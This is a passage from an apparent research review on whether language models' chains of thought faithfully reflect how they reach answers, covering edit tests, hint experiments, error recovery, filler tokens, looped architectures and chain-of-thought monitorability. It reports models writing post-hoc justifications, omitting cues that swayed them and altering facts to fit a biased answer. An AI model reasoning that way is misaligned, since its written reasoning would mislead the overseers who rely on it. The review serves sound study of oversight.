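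This is why Wan and colleagues can treat a stable answer and an unfaithful chain as separate things. They use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between the chain and the final answer. Suppose a model answers B without reasoning, then writes an argument for B and answers B again. Its answer hasn't changed, but it agrees with the chain and may even depend on it. Comparing answers with and without reasoning can't distinguish this model from one that ignores its chain. An edit test might, because swapping in an argument for C would change the answer only if the model relies on its chain.

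The prior and the chain are only correlated, and an easy question could by itself produce both a confident prior and a short chain. Wan and colleagues sorted the questions into narrow bands by entropy and correlated the bands' averages. Averaging removes most of the noise, so the correlations look stronger than they would for single questions. They also tested a prediction made in advance, which was only partly supported. If strong priors about facts limit reasoning, supplying the facts should make reasoning more useful. On StrategyQA, doing so roughly doubled the gain from reasoning for Mistral and Llama3 but slightly reduced it for OLMo2.

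### Confidence along the chain

A prior and a final answer are only the two ends of the process. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, filled in the middle by measuring the probability of the model's eventual answer after every step of its chain. If a_f is that answer and r₁ to r_N are the steps, the measurements are

cᵢ = P(a_f | q, r₁, ..., rᵢ), for i = 0 to N,

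so c₀ comes from the prior. A flat line at a high value is what one would expect of post-hoc reasoning, while a rising line suggests that the steps are adding something.

The study compared three kinds of model on tasks where chains of thought usually help little, such as common sense, law school admission questions and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Some models were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Two were full reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. The rest were distilled reasoning models, smaller models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on chains written by its model R1.

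The final answer differed from the model's first choice in 25% of cases for the instruction-tuned models, 24% for the full reasoning models and 65% for the distilled ones. So reinforcement learning on long chains didn't make models change their answers more often on these tasks. When the answer changed, the new one was correct more often for the full reasoning models than for the instruction-tuned ones.

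The 65% may reflect the distilled models' first choices as much as their chains. A model that picked its first choice at random would later change it about 80% of the time on five-option questions and half the time on yes/no questions, so 65% across these tasks is not far from the rate expected from guessing. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the distilled models also started with much higher entropy. These models may have very little prior to preserve, at least in a form they can express without reasoning. The instruction-tuned models often matched the distilled models' final accuracy while relying on the chain far less.

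Instruction-tuned models' confidence stayed mostly flat over the chain, except on hard tasks such as GPQA, where it fluctuated without helping accuracy much. Distilled models' confidence rose clearly, often with a jump at the very last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take the jump as a sign that the model needed its whole chain, but the last step usually states the answer, and copying it would produce the same jump. The earlier steps may well have mattered, since the model had to arrive at that answer somehow, but we can't tell how much from the jump.

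QwQ-32B was an intermediate case. Its confidence shifted noticeably along the chain even when its final answer matched its first. A test that compared only those two answers would count these chains as idle, although the model may have considered an alternative and rejected it.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also added misleading cues to the prompt, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and tracked the models' confidence in the cued answer over the course of the chain. In two of the smaller distilled models, confidence often rose during chains that never acknowledged the cue. In the full reasoning models, it started high and stayed high, even when the model wrote that the cue had decided its answer. The smaller models' chains therefore seem to have influenced the answer despite omitting the cue, while the full reasoning models' chains seem to have had little effect even when they acknowledged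 it.

### Prompts that supply the answer

Interpreting a flat line requires knowing what the measurement looks like when the answer is available from the start. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide this positive control in *Self-Commitment Latency*. They had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solve each of 50 GSM8K problems twice, once normally and once with the correct answer given in the prompt as "Hint: the answer is X".

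They cut each chain every 30 tokens and sampled five forced answers at each cut. Commitment latency is the fraction of the chain written by the first cut at which at least four of the five answers match the model's final answer. The median was 0.727 without the hint and 0.032 with it. In a random pair of one unhinted and one hinted chain, the unhinted chain had the higher latency about 88% of the time, counting ties as half. Among the 40 problems that the model solved both with and without the hint, the figure was 93%, so the method isn't simply detecting wrong answers.

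The control confirms that forced answers settle early when the answer is known early. It doesn't show that the hinted chains had no effect, because the hint remained in the prompt during every forced answer and the model could copy it at any point. Early commitment doesn't imply a hint either, since the model committed early on some easy problems with or without one. In four of the 50 hinted runs, the model gave a wrong answer despite the hint, and it committed late in those runs.

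Drops in the model's commitment to an answer separated the two kinds of chain no better than chance. Shen and colleagues had first expected to see these drops in ordinary reasoning, as the model revised its guesses. But on these problems, the model without a hint mostly lacked the answer until late in its reasoning and then had it, with little visible wavering.

### Contradictory answers in unedited chains

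Researchers can interrupt a model's reasoning by forcing an answer, or remove it by asking for a direct answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, instead looked for the influence of a prior in unedited chains of thought, using prompts without hints. They asked pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate conversations. Exactly one answer in each pair should be Yes, but models sometimes argued for Yes both times or No both times.

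One pair of questions concerns the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and answered No. When asked the reverse, it wrote that the two places are too far apart for "south of" to mean anything, and answered No again. It answered No in 198 of 200 runs of the first question and 126 of 200 runs of the second. In other pairs, the models changed the facts instead, for example by citing a different release date for the same film.

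The dataset has 4,834 pairs, and each of 15 leading models answered every question ten times. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- Accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Questions of that type, such as which of two books is shorter, showed a lean of at least 5% towards Yes or No across the whole group.
- The version with lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

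| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking for up to 1,024 tokens | 0.04% |

The last figure represents two pairs. More reasoning didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a slightly higher rate when it could think for up to 64,000 tokens, because it went on to invent reasons for a Yes or a No where, with a smaller budget, it had sometimes declined to answer for lack of information.

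Random variation accounts for some of the unfaithful pairs. When Arcuschin and colleagues sampled many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates of such pairs, about 76% of the pairs still counted as unfaithful. The rates for GPT-4o-mini hardly changed with the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is.

The prior applies to a type of question rather than to a particular river or film. Arcuschin and colleagues think that the model first leans towards Yes or No and then writes reasons to fit. They acknowledge that rewording the question may instead change which facts the model recalls, and that these facts may decide the answer. In that case the answer would still depend on the written reasoning, but the reasoning would rest on bad information. Two findings count against this explanation. Models sometimes systematically altered their facts between the two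 versions of a question, and probes could partly predict the lean from the model's activations before any reasoning began.

The method detects post-hoc reasoning only when it justifies an answer that is wrong for one of the two questions, so these rates don't estimate how much reasoning is post-hoc. A model that knows which film is older, answers from that knowledge and writes a justification afterwards will get both versions right and pass the test. Such cases probably explain part of the low rate in models that know more.

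### What one forward pass can compute

No matter how much a model knows, it is limited in what it can work out before it writes anything. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer does many computations in parallel, but it can use only the results of the layers below it. A model with L layers therefore has about L sequential stages in one forward pass, regardless of how many steps the question takes.

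In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a threshold circuit of constant depth can simulate any transformer whose numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Each gate in such a circuit turns on when enough of its inputs are on, and constant depth means that the longest path through the gates doesn't grow with the input. Complexity theorists call the class of problems these circuits can solve TC⁰. Most of them believe that some fairly simple sequential problems lie outside TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer of this kind can solve those problems at every length in one pass.

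Written steps remove the limit because the model feeds each token it writes back into its first layer. If it writes T tokens before answering, the longest sequence of dependent operations grows from about L to about L × (T + 1). In 2024 Merrill and Sabharwal proved, under some assumptions about the architecture, that the gain depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. Logarithmic growth adds only a little. With linear growth, a transformer can do anything that a machine with fixed memory can do in one pass over the input. With polynomial growth, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

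The theorem doesn't quite cover Xin's box puzzle, in which no model beat chance on four or more swaps without written steps. Most theorists believe that tracking swaps among five or more boxes lies outside TC⁰, but Xin's version has four boxes, for which constant depth is enough in principle for any number of swaps. Those models failed because training had not given them a suitable parallel method, although one exists.

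The theorem also concerns what happens as problems grow without limit, so it doesn't show whether a particular model needs its chain for a particular question. But when a problem clearly needs more sequential steps than the model has layers, and no shortcut is available, a correct answer must have used the written text. If the answer stays the same after an edit to such a chain, that is evidence of recovery, redundancy or copying, not of an answer the model had settled on before writing. Few of the multiple-choice questions in the previous section need nearly that many steps.

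### Computation over meaningless text

Written tokens give a model extra computation as well as a place to record results. In 2024 Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman separated the two by training small transformers to answer after a row of dots. One task was to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A list of 20 numbers has 1,140 possible triples, and the model can check each one independently. With the dots, the models solved problems they could not solve when they had to answer immediately.

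The dots helped because each one adds a position where the network can do some of the work, and the final position can then combine the results. They don't add depth, because the experimenter fixes them in advance, so no intermediate result can pass from the top layer back to the bottom one. The longest sequence of operations is still about L. Filler tokens can therefore help with many small checks done in parallel, but not with a long calculation where each step depends on the previous one.

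Models did not easily learn to use the dots. Pfau and colleagues had to train them on examples that broke the problem into parallel pieces, and training on ordinary step-by-step chains did not work. This fits the 2023 result, in which dots did not improve the accuracy of a large model that had no such training.

More recent models seem to have acquired some ability to benefit from filler text. In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had models answer mathematics problems without written reasoning, sometimes after a string of irrelevant numbers or several repeats of the question. These additions didn't help models from before 2024, but they raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from about 45% to about 51%. Replacing a long chain of thought with equally long filler may therefore leave a newer model with some of the computation that the chain provided. Replacing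 it with a single ellipsis, as Zaman and Srivastava do, mostly avoids this problem.

Text that looks like reasoning can also be no more informative than dots. In 2025 Kaya Stechly and colleagues trained transformers on mazes, each paired with the steps a standard search algorithm took to solve it. They trained other transformers on mazes paired with the steps for different mazes. The second group did about as well as the first, and sometimes better on mazes unlike those in training. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* later found similar results with other problems.

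These models were trained from the start on traces whose content did not help solve the problem, so they had to produce their answers without using that content. The experiments are weak evidence about a model trained on valid chains, because that training encourages the model to use the numbers it writes down.

### Better base models and recurrent depth

Models can answer a growing share of questions without written reasoning. Greenblatt also measured this growth by how long the problems would take a person. Claude Opus 4.5, answering immediately, solved about half of the mathematics problems that would take a strong school competitor around three and a half minutes. The human time for problems that models could solve about half the time had been doubling about every nine months. A language model estimated these human times.

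OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) connects the ability to reason without a written chain to perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the next token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. OpenAI found that base models (networks not yet trained in conversation or reasoning) reasoned better without a chain when they had lower perplexity. Some changes to the architecture also improved reasoning without a chain. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence that the perplexity of base models correlates strongly with what the models developed from them can do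 without written reasoning.

Perplexity usually falls as developers add parameters, data and computing power together, so the correlation doesn't show which of these matter. Regardless of which matter, edit tests compare an old model with a new one fairly only if the questions are equally hard for both without reasoning.

One architectural change that can add to this ability is looping, in which the network sends each token through the same block of layers several times. Researchers call this recurrent depth or a looped transformer. If a 60-layer model runs a block of 20 layers three times, a forward pass has 100 sequential stages, but the model stores only 60 layers. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) described a "looping reasoning architecture" in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026), who credits The Information with the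 first report, explains the method in *Fortune*.

Kahn presents the loops as reasoning that never appears in the chain of thought. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that looping doesn't by itself suppress a written chain. It adds hidden computation before each token, as ordinary layers do. A model that does more computation per token may need to write fewer tokens, but the same could be true of any larger model.

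Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the suggestion that the technique had made Astra's reasoning less transparent. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who gave the most specific public figure when he said that the depth of computation in the company's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That difference is small compared with the effect of written reasoning, because doubling L doubles the number of sequential stages, whereas a chain of a thousand tokens multiplies it by about a thousand.

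The theoretical limit also applies to a model that loops a fixed number of times, because its depth still doesn't grow with the problem. The limit no longer applies if the model can loop more on longer inputs. In 2025 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that depth growing only with the logarithm of the input's length is enough to track the state of any machine with fixed memory. Such a model could in principle solve Xin's puzzle for any fixed number of boxes and any number of swaps without writing down any arrangements, and its answer could stay the same however an experimenter edited the chain.

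## Changing one step and letting the model continue

When an experimenter changes one step of a chain of thought and lets the model continue, the model can correct the error in later steps. Lanham and colleagues did this in their mistake test. A few months earlier, in April 2023, the AI safety researcher Leo Gao made a simpler edit, changing only one number, and GPT-4 usually still reached the right answer.

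### Gao's number edits

Gao gave each model problems from GSM8K and kept the chains of thought that ended in a correct answer. In each chain, Gao picked a number at random and replaced it with a different number at most 3 away. Gao then deleted everything after the changed number and had the model write the rest of the chain and a new answer. A model that strictly followed the text would almost always carry the error through to a wrong answer.

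| Setting (n = 100 each) | Accuracy with the original chain | Error did not propagate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no worked examples | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 base model, two worked examples | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5, no worked examples | 0.43 | 0.33 |

The last column covers only problems the model originally solved. For GPT-3.5 that leaves about 43 chains, so its 0.33 could be off by 0.14 in either direction, but GPT-4 still clearly recovered more often. The base model's figure is too close to GPT-4's to tell which is higher, which suggests that the ability to recover doesn't come mainly from GPT-4's later training as an assistant.

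Knowing the answers before it wrote anything can't fully explain why GPT-4 recovered from altered numbers. Gao had it answer in a single forward pass, without a chain, and then looked only at problems where this direct answer was wrong and the answer after the original chain was right. GPT-4 had needed written reasoning for these problems, so if it could recover only by already knowing the answer, nearly every altered number should have made it fail. It still recovered in 65% of cases. Knowing the answer in advance may have helped on the other problems.

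### A corrected misprint or an unstated computation

Gao suggested two possible mechanisms, typo correction and "subsurface cognition", which is computation that never appears in the text. Suppose the edit makes the cafeteria chain begin with 23 - 20 = 5, and the model continues from there and still answers 9.

On the first reading, the model treats the 5 as a misprint. After processing "23 - 20 =", it gives a high probability to 3. The experimenter puts a 5 there instead, but later forward passes can still use the activations that led to the prediction of 3. The model then writes "3 + 6 = 9", much as a person reads past a misspelled word. It still does most of the calculation in the written steps and relies on them as usual, despite the one wrong digit.

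On the second reading, the model writes "They bought 6 more, so they have 9", or even "5 + 6 = 9". Anyone checking the chain would find that the written steps don't support 9. The network must have done the subtraction and the addition from the question, or kept a running total separate from the written one.

A single continuation often isn't enough to tell whether the model corrected the 5 to a 3 as a misprint or worked out the total from the question. It could write "5 + 6 = 9" in either case, since a model that silently corrected the misprint might still copy the 5 from the page while adding with the 3. Repeating the error, as in "23 - 20 = 5. They have 5 apples left," can help distinguish the two explanations. The same misprint rarely happens twice, so a model that only corrects misprints should recover less often. The repetition should have less effect on a model that works out the total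 from the question, because it doesn't need the 5.

### Visible and silent recoveries

Yee, Li and colleagues (*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, 2024) ran this comparison as part of a larger study based on Gao's method. They used GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on four sets of math word problems, and checked by hand that each altered number was essential to the answer. Gao had picked numbers at random, so some could have been step labels or other figures that did not affect the answer.

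Three annotators read every continuation that reached the right answer. They labeled a recovery "faithful" if the model named the error, redid the calculation, or gave the correct value immediately after the wrong one. They labeled it "unfaithful" if the right answer appeared with no sign of a correction, or after text that made no sense. "Visible" and "silent" are clearer names, because the first group includes continuations that give the correct value without mentioning the mistake.

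The first experiment varied the size of the error by adding either 1 or 101 to a number, on the assumption that a larger error is easier to notice. These are the results on GSM8K, as shares of all continuations.

| Model | Amount added | All recoveries | Visible | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 79% | 51% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 98% | 81% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 68% | 3% | 65% |
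| Claude 3 Opus | 101 | 90% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 32% | 3% | 29% |
| Llama 3 70B | 101 | 79% | 7% | 72% |

All three models recovered more often from large errors, but only GPT-4 usually wrote out the correction. A second experiment made the chain look careless by replacing ten letters or other non-numerical characters before the error with random ones. On GSM8K, GPT-4's visible recoveries rose from 52% to 69% and its silent recoveries fell from 27% to 14%. Claude recovered from almost every error in the noisy text, nearly always silently. Perhaps an error is more likely in text that already has many misprints, or Claude may have stopped relying on the damaged text and gone back to the question. Asking the models to notice and fix mistakes made visible recoveries more common in all three.

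The third experiment used only GPT-4 and compared kinds of error. Some edits miscopied a number from the question or from earlier in the chain. Others changed the result of a calculation to a false one, in either one place or two. Each cell lists visible recoveries first and silent ones second.

| Error | MultiArith | ASDiv | SVAMP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscopied number | 73% / 27% | 67% / 31% | 68% / 30% | 58% / 37% |
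| False result, stated once | 68% / 9% | 51% / 23% | 55% / 21% | 52% / 27% |
| False result, stated twice | 25% / 7% | 16% / 36% | 14% / 41% | 13% / 14% |

GPT-4 almost always recovered from a miscopied number, which it could look up in the earlier text. When a false result appeared twice, visible recoveries became much rarer on all four datasets, as the misprint reading predicts. Silent recoveries also became rarer on MultiArith and GSM8K, but they became more common on ASDiv and SVAMP, which a corrected misprint doesn't easily explain. Many ASDiv and SVAMP problems take only one or two operations, so GPT-4 may have worked out the total directly from the question. Both mechanisms probably occur, and which one a model can use may depend partly on the length of the problem.

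Yee and colleagues conclude that visible and silent recoveries have distinct mechanisms, because the same change often moved them in opposite directions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because when GPT-4 recovers from 98% of errors, any rise in visible recoveries must be mostly matched by a fall in silent ones. A single recovery mechanism would give the same pattern if the model's tendency to write down the correction varied. In Llama, both kinds also rose together when the error was large.

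### Nine reasoning models and seven edits

Reasoning models practise rechecking their work during training. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. Every model had solved all of these problems when its chain of thought was left unedited.

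The researchers cut each chain at the step nearest to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, made one of seven edits, and let the same model continue from the edited chain. They ran each continuation eight times and counted a problem as recovered if at least five of the eight ended in the right answer. In total, they ran about 2.9 million continuations.

Recovery was near-perfect for most combinations of model and edit in all three subjects. Larger models generally did better, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model did worst. The strongest models kept more than 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning. The criterion for recovery is fairly generous, since a problem counts as recovered even if three of its eight continuations fail.

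Early edits reduced accuracy more than late ones. An early edit leaves the model with fewer correct steps to rely on and more of the solution to write. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) report the same pattern for Gemma-2-9B, a smaller model without this training. Errors a quarter of the way through its chains led to wrong answers in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through. They attribute part of the difference to the number of steps remaining.

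To see how the models recovered, von Recum and colleagues had a language model label whether each of the 20 sentences after an edit expressed doubt, as in "Wait, no, that's not quite right". In unedited chains, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after an edit, especially when the inserted text was false or irrelevant, and returned to its usual level within about five sentences. When the experimenters inserted a correct step written by another model, one model wrote "Wait", checked the step and accepted it.

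Expressions of doubt were slightly more common in continuations that reached the right answer, but that doesn't show they helped. Adding the word "Wait" after the edit tested this more directly. On logic problems, it raised the share of recovered problems by 20.5 percentage points when the edit, made at the earliest cut, was the opening of an unrelated chain of thought. After a wrong step or a false mathematical fact, it raised the share by about one point or less. Doubt seems to help when the edit changes the subject, but these models usually recovered from ordinary errors without it.

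Paraphrase was the most consistently harmful edit, although it introduced no error. A separate model rewrote the whole chain up to the cut, and a manual comparison of 100 rewritten chains with their originals confirmed that the content was unchanged. The rewriting removed most of the hedging. Only 6.8% of the rewritten sentences expressed doubt, and only 7.6% of the sentences the models wrote afterwards did. The models also tended to stop sooner. Paraphrase did almost no harm in Lanham and colleagues' test, but their short chains presumably contained little checking to remove. The harm to long chains suggests that the habit of checking matters as well as the facts in the chain, but the rewriting changed too much of the style to show that the loss of doubt was the cause.

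The models also wrote more text when they recovered. The table shows the median change in length across the nine models, relative to the original chain and excluding the inserted text.

| Edit | Median change in length |
|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | +6% |
| Paraphrase of the chain so far | -37% |
| Paragraph from Wikipedia | +158% |
| Random characters in the last step | +18% |
| Wrong reasoning step | +16% |
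| False mathematical fact | +20% |
| Opening of an unrelated chain | +35% |

The means are much higher. A Wikipedia paragraph lengthened chains by more than 200% on average at every cut, and by 665% in the smallest model. Phi-4-reasoning-plus raises all the means because its chains grew by more than 330% after every edit, even when the edit used a correct step. That growth probably reflects how the model resumes an interrupted chain more than how it responds to errors.

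The extra length is evidence that the edits affected the models even when the answers stayed the same. If a model ignored its chain, a false step should not make it write 16% more or produce doubts about the last line.

### Arithmetic errors in small models

Small models are much less reliable at this. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the opening steps of GSM8K solutions and had the models finish them. In one condition, an equation in those steps had a false result, such as 9 × 4 = 15. Each condition used 100 problems. The table shows accuracy for seven of the models.

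| Model | After correct steps | After a false equation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

The two smallest models lost 58 and 56 percentage points, and the average loss across all 13 models was 18 points. Other changes to the opening steps caused smaller losses. Converting units partway through led to an average loss of 9 points, though many of the questions don't specify the unit for the answer. Adding a false claim attributed to the problem's author, removing steps, and adding irrelevant steps each caused a loss of 3 points or less.

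The models handled the errors differently. In one problem, the opening steps gave 42 + 14 as 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 without comment and gave the wrong answer. In another, the opening steps gave 40 - 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash recalculated it as 33 and added a note calling the 89 a typo. Mistral Large proposed reviewing the partial solution and correcting any mistakes, then redid the whole calculation correctly without identifying which number was wrong.

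Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 points here but seems much more robust in Jia and Mu's experiment, where it carried numerical errors through to a wrong answer in only 12.4% of its GSM8K continuations. Jia and Mu changed a number or an operator, so many of their edits contradicted the question, whereas Aravindan and Kejriwal always made the result of a calculation false. In Jia and Mu's example, a girl with 5 apples buys 3 more, and the edit changes the 3 to 7. This difference in edits probably explains a good part of the gap, since GPT-4 recovered from nearly all miscopied numbers but from fewer false results. Jia and Mu also edited chains the model had written itself, while Aravindan and Kejriwal used solutions from the dataset.

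It isn't clear which way that last difference should shift the results. In an example from *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), a model corrected the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 when it came from a user, but ended its turn without correcting it when the model appeared to have just written it itself. So a model may leave a false statement in what looks like its own text even when it can identify it as false.

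Difficulty matters more than the wording of the error. Gemma-2-9B carried numerical errors through to a wrong answer in 3.9% of its continuations on GSM8K and 64.5% on a harder set of multi-step arithmetic problems. In Gao's follow-up, however, GPT-4 recovered almost as often on the problems it couldn't answer directly. GPT-4 couldn't answer those problems without a chain of thought, while the arithmetic problems are hard for Gemma even with one, and a model that struggles to get through the steps is less likely to repair them. That would also help explain why small models did so badly on false equations, though the Gemma 3 and Llama models solved about 95% of the problems when the opening steps were correct.

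### What recovery shows about the chain

When a model writes "Wait, 23 - 20 is 3" and still reaches the original answer of 9, it has used its chain of thought. It corrected the edited step and continued from the correction. A simple edit test would nonetheless treat the unchanged answer as evidence that the model didn't use the chain.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes silent error correction as a sign that the answer came from computation beyond the written steps. This is reasonable if no written step leads to the answer, but a model can also write out the corrected steps without pointing out the error. In one case from *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, a woman collects 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The experimenters started the model's reasoning with 3 + 4 = 6, and the model concluded that she makes $20. In its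 response after the reasoning, it wrote that 3 + 4 = 7 and 16 - 7 = 9, so she makes $18.

The paper calls this hidden self-correction and reports it in 55 to 78% of GSM8K cases for three distilled reasoning models. The two larger models did it at similar rates when the problems had new names and numbers, so they hadn't just memorised the answers. The error stays uncorrected in the reasoning, and something must have prompted the model to redo the sum. But the recovery is only partly hidden, because the model writes out the new sum after the reasoning, and the final answer follows from it.

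The line between visible and silent recovery is therefore hard to draw consistently. Jia and Mu had a language model classify about 15,000 recoveries under four sets of instructions. The share it classed as silent ranged from 4% to 89%, depending mainly on how the instructions treated continuations that used the right number without comment. The instructions didn't affect the number of errors that led to wrong answers. Two human annotators agreed on 97% of a sample, and their labels came closest to the model's labels under the instructions that gave 89%. Under those instructions, "3 + 6 = 9" after a false 5 would be silent, while Yee and colleagues would count it as visible. Any comparison of rates from the two studies has to account for this difference.

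Only silent recoveries, where the answer appears with no written support, point to computation outside the text. There is some independent evidence that networks can do such computation. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained probes that could read the correct sum of two three-digit numbers from a model's activations even when the model had written a wrong one. But a model won't necessarily use a correct value that is present in its activations. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, could detect faulty chains quite accurately from activations while the model still expressed high confidence in them, but four attempts to use this signal to fix the errors failed.

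Models don't always recover silently, either. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), models continued from a wrong step on tasks such as small Sudoku puzzles, and never corrected the error without first writing that they had made a mistake. Silent recovery may also involve only one number, so a model that uses 3 where the chain has 5 can still depend on every other line.

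Recovery from an inserted error also doesn't reliably predict whether a model will recover from its own errors. The distilled models often reached the right answer after an inserted error, but when their own reasoning on GSM8K went wrong, they and a small Qwen model did so in only about 5 to 11% of cases, according to figures in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. An inserted error is usually one the model would not have made, so the model is already able to recover from it.

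## Shapley values for the numbers in a chain

Redundancy can hide a model's dependence on its chain of thought, just as error recovery can. If a chain states in three places that 9 apples are left, blanking one of the 9s doesn't change the answer, whether the model uses all three or ignores them.

Single steps of long chains rarely matter on their own. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) removed steps one at a time from the chains of four reasoning models and found that at most 8.9% of steps were necessary for any model and dataset. This doesn't show that the models could have done without all the other steps at once. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) also got negative results from editing single steps, and attributes them to redundancy among steps.

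*Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* (Gao, 2023), the post that reported the number edits on GPT-4, also proposed a way to divide credit among the copies. Shapley values come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on how a group of players should divide what they earn together. Here the players are the numbers in the text, and the quantity divided among them is the probability of a later token.

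### The formula

Let N be the set of n earlier numbers and S any selection of them. Let v(S) be the log-probability that the model gives to a later token, such as the 9 in the answer, when only the numbers in S are visible. The Shapley value of number i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every selection S that leaves out i, including the empty one.

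The right-hand bracket is the rise in log-probability when number i becomes visible alongside S. The left-hand bracket is the weight on that rise. The numbers can be revealed one at a time in n! orders, and *Compositional RL* (2026) explains that the weight is the fraction of these orders in which the members of S all come before i and all the other numbers come after it. The Shapley value is therefore the rise when i appears, averaged over all orders. The leave-one-out effect, v(N) − v(N without i), is one of the differences in this sum.

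Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, list four properties that together single out this formula:

- **Efficiency.** The values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between showing all the numbers and showing none.
- **Symmetry.** Two numbers that always make the same difference get the same value.
- **Nullity.** A number that never makes a difference gets 0.
- **Linearity.** If v is a weighted sum of two other value functions, the Shapley values are the same weighted sum.

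### Three copies of one value

Gao gives the example of a model that takes a vote among three copies of a value in its context. Let v(S) be 1 if at least two copies are intact and 0 otherwise. v is 1 when all three copies are intact and still 1 when any one is removed, so every leave-one-out effect is 0.

For the Shapley value of copy 1, there are four selections of the other copies to consider.

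| Other copies visible | Weight | v without copy 1 | v with copy 1 | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy 2 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Copy 3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Copies 2 and 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 1/3. By symmetry, the other two copies also get 1/3, so the three values sum to 1, as efficiency requires. Counting orders gives the same result, because whichever copy appears second completes the majority, and each copy is second in two of the six orders.

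However, a Shapley value of 1/3 doesn't show that the model takes a majority vote. The values would be the same if any single copy were enough, or if the model needed all three.

| Copies the model needs | Leave-one-out effect of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0 | 1/3 |
| Any two | 0 | 1/3 |
| All three | 1 | 1/3 |

When every leave-one-out effect is near zero, the total v(N) − v(∅) shows whether the numbers matter jointly. A total near zero suggests that the model can predict the token without them. A large total means that they are redundant, so the model can do without any one of them if it has the rest. Computing the total takes only two forward passes, and the full Shapley calculation is needed only to divide the credit among the numbers.

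### Gao's attributions

In the attribution analysis, Gao replaced numbers with underscores instead of changing them by up to 3, as in the earlier edits. For each number in a chain of thought, Gao calculated the Shapley values of the numbers before it, set any negative values to 0, and divided the rest by their sum so that they added up to 1. Negative values were uncommon, and Gao calls removing them somewhat unprincipled.

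Doing this separately for each of n numbers would take on the order of n × 2ⁿ forward passes. Gao needed only about 2ⁿ, because one pass gives next-token probabilities at every position and each prediction depends only on the text before it. Gao ran every pattern of blanks for the last number, stored the log-probability of the correct number at each underscore, and used these values as v(S) for all the earlier numbers without further passes.

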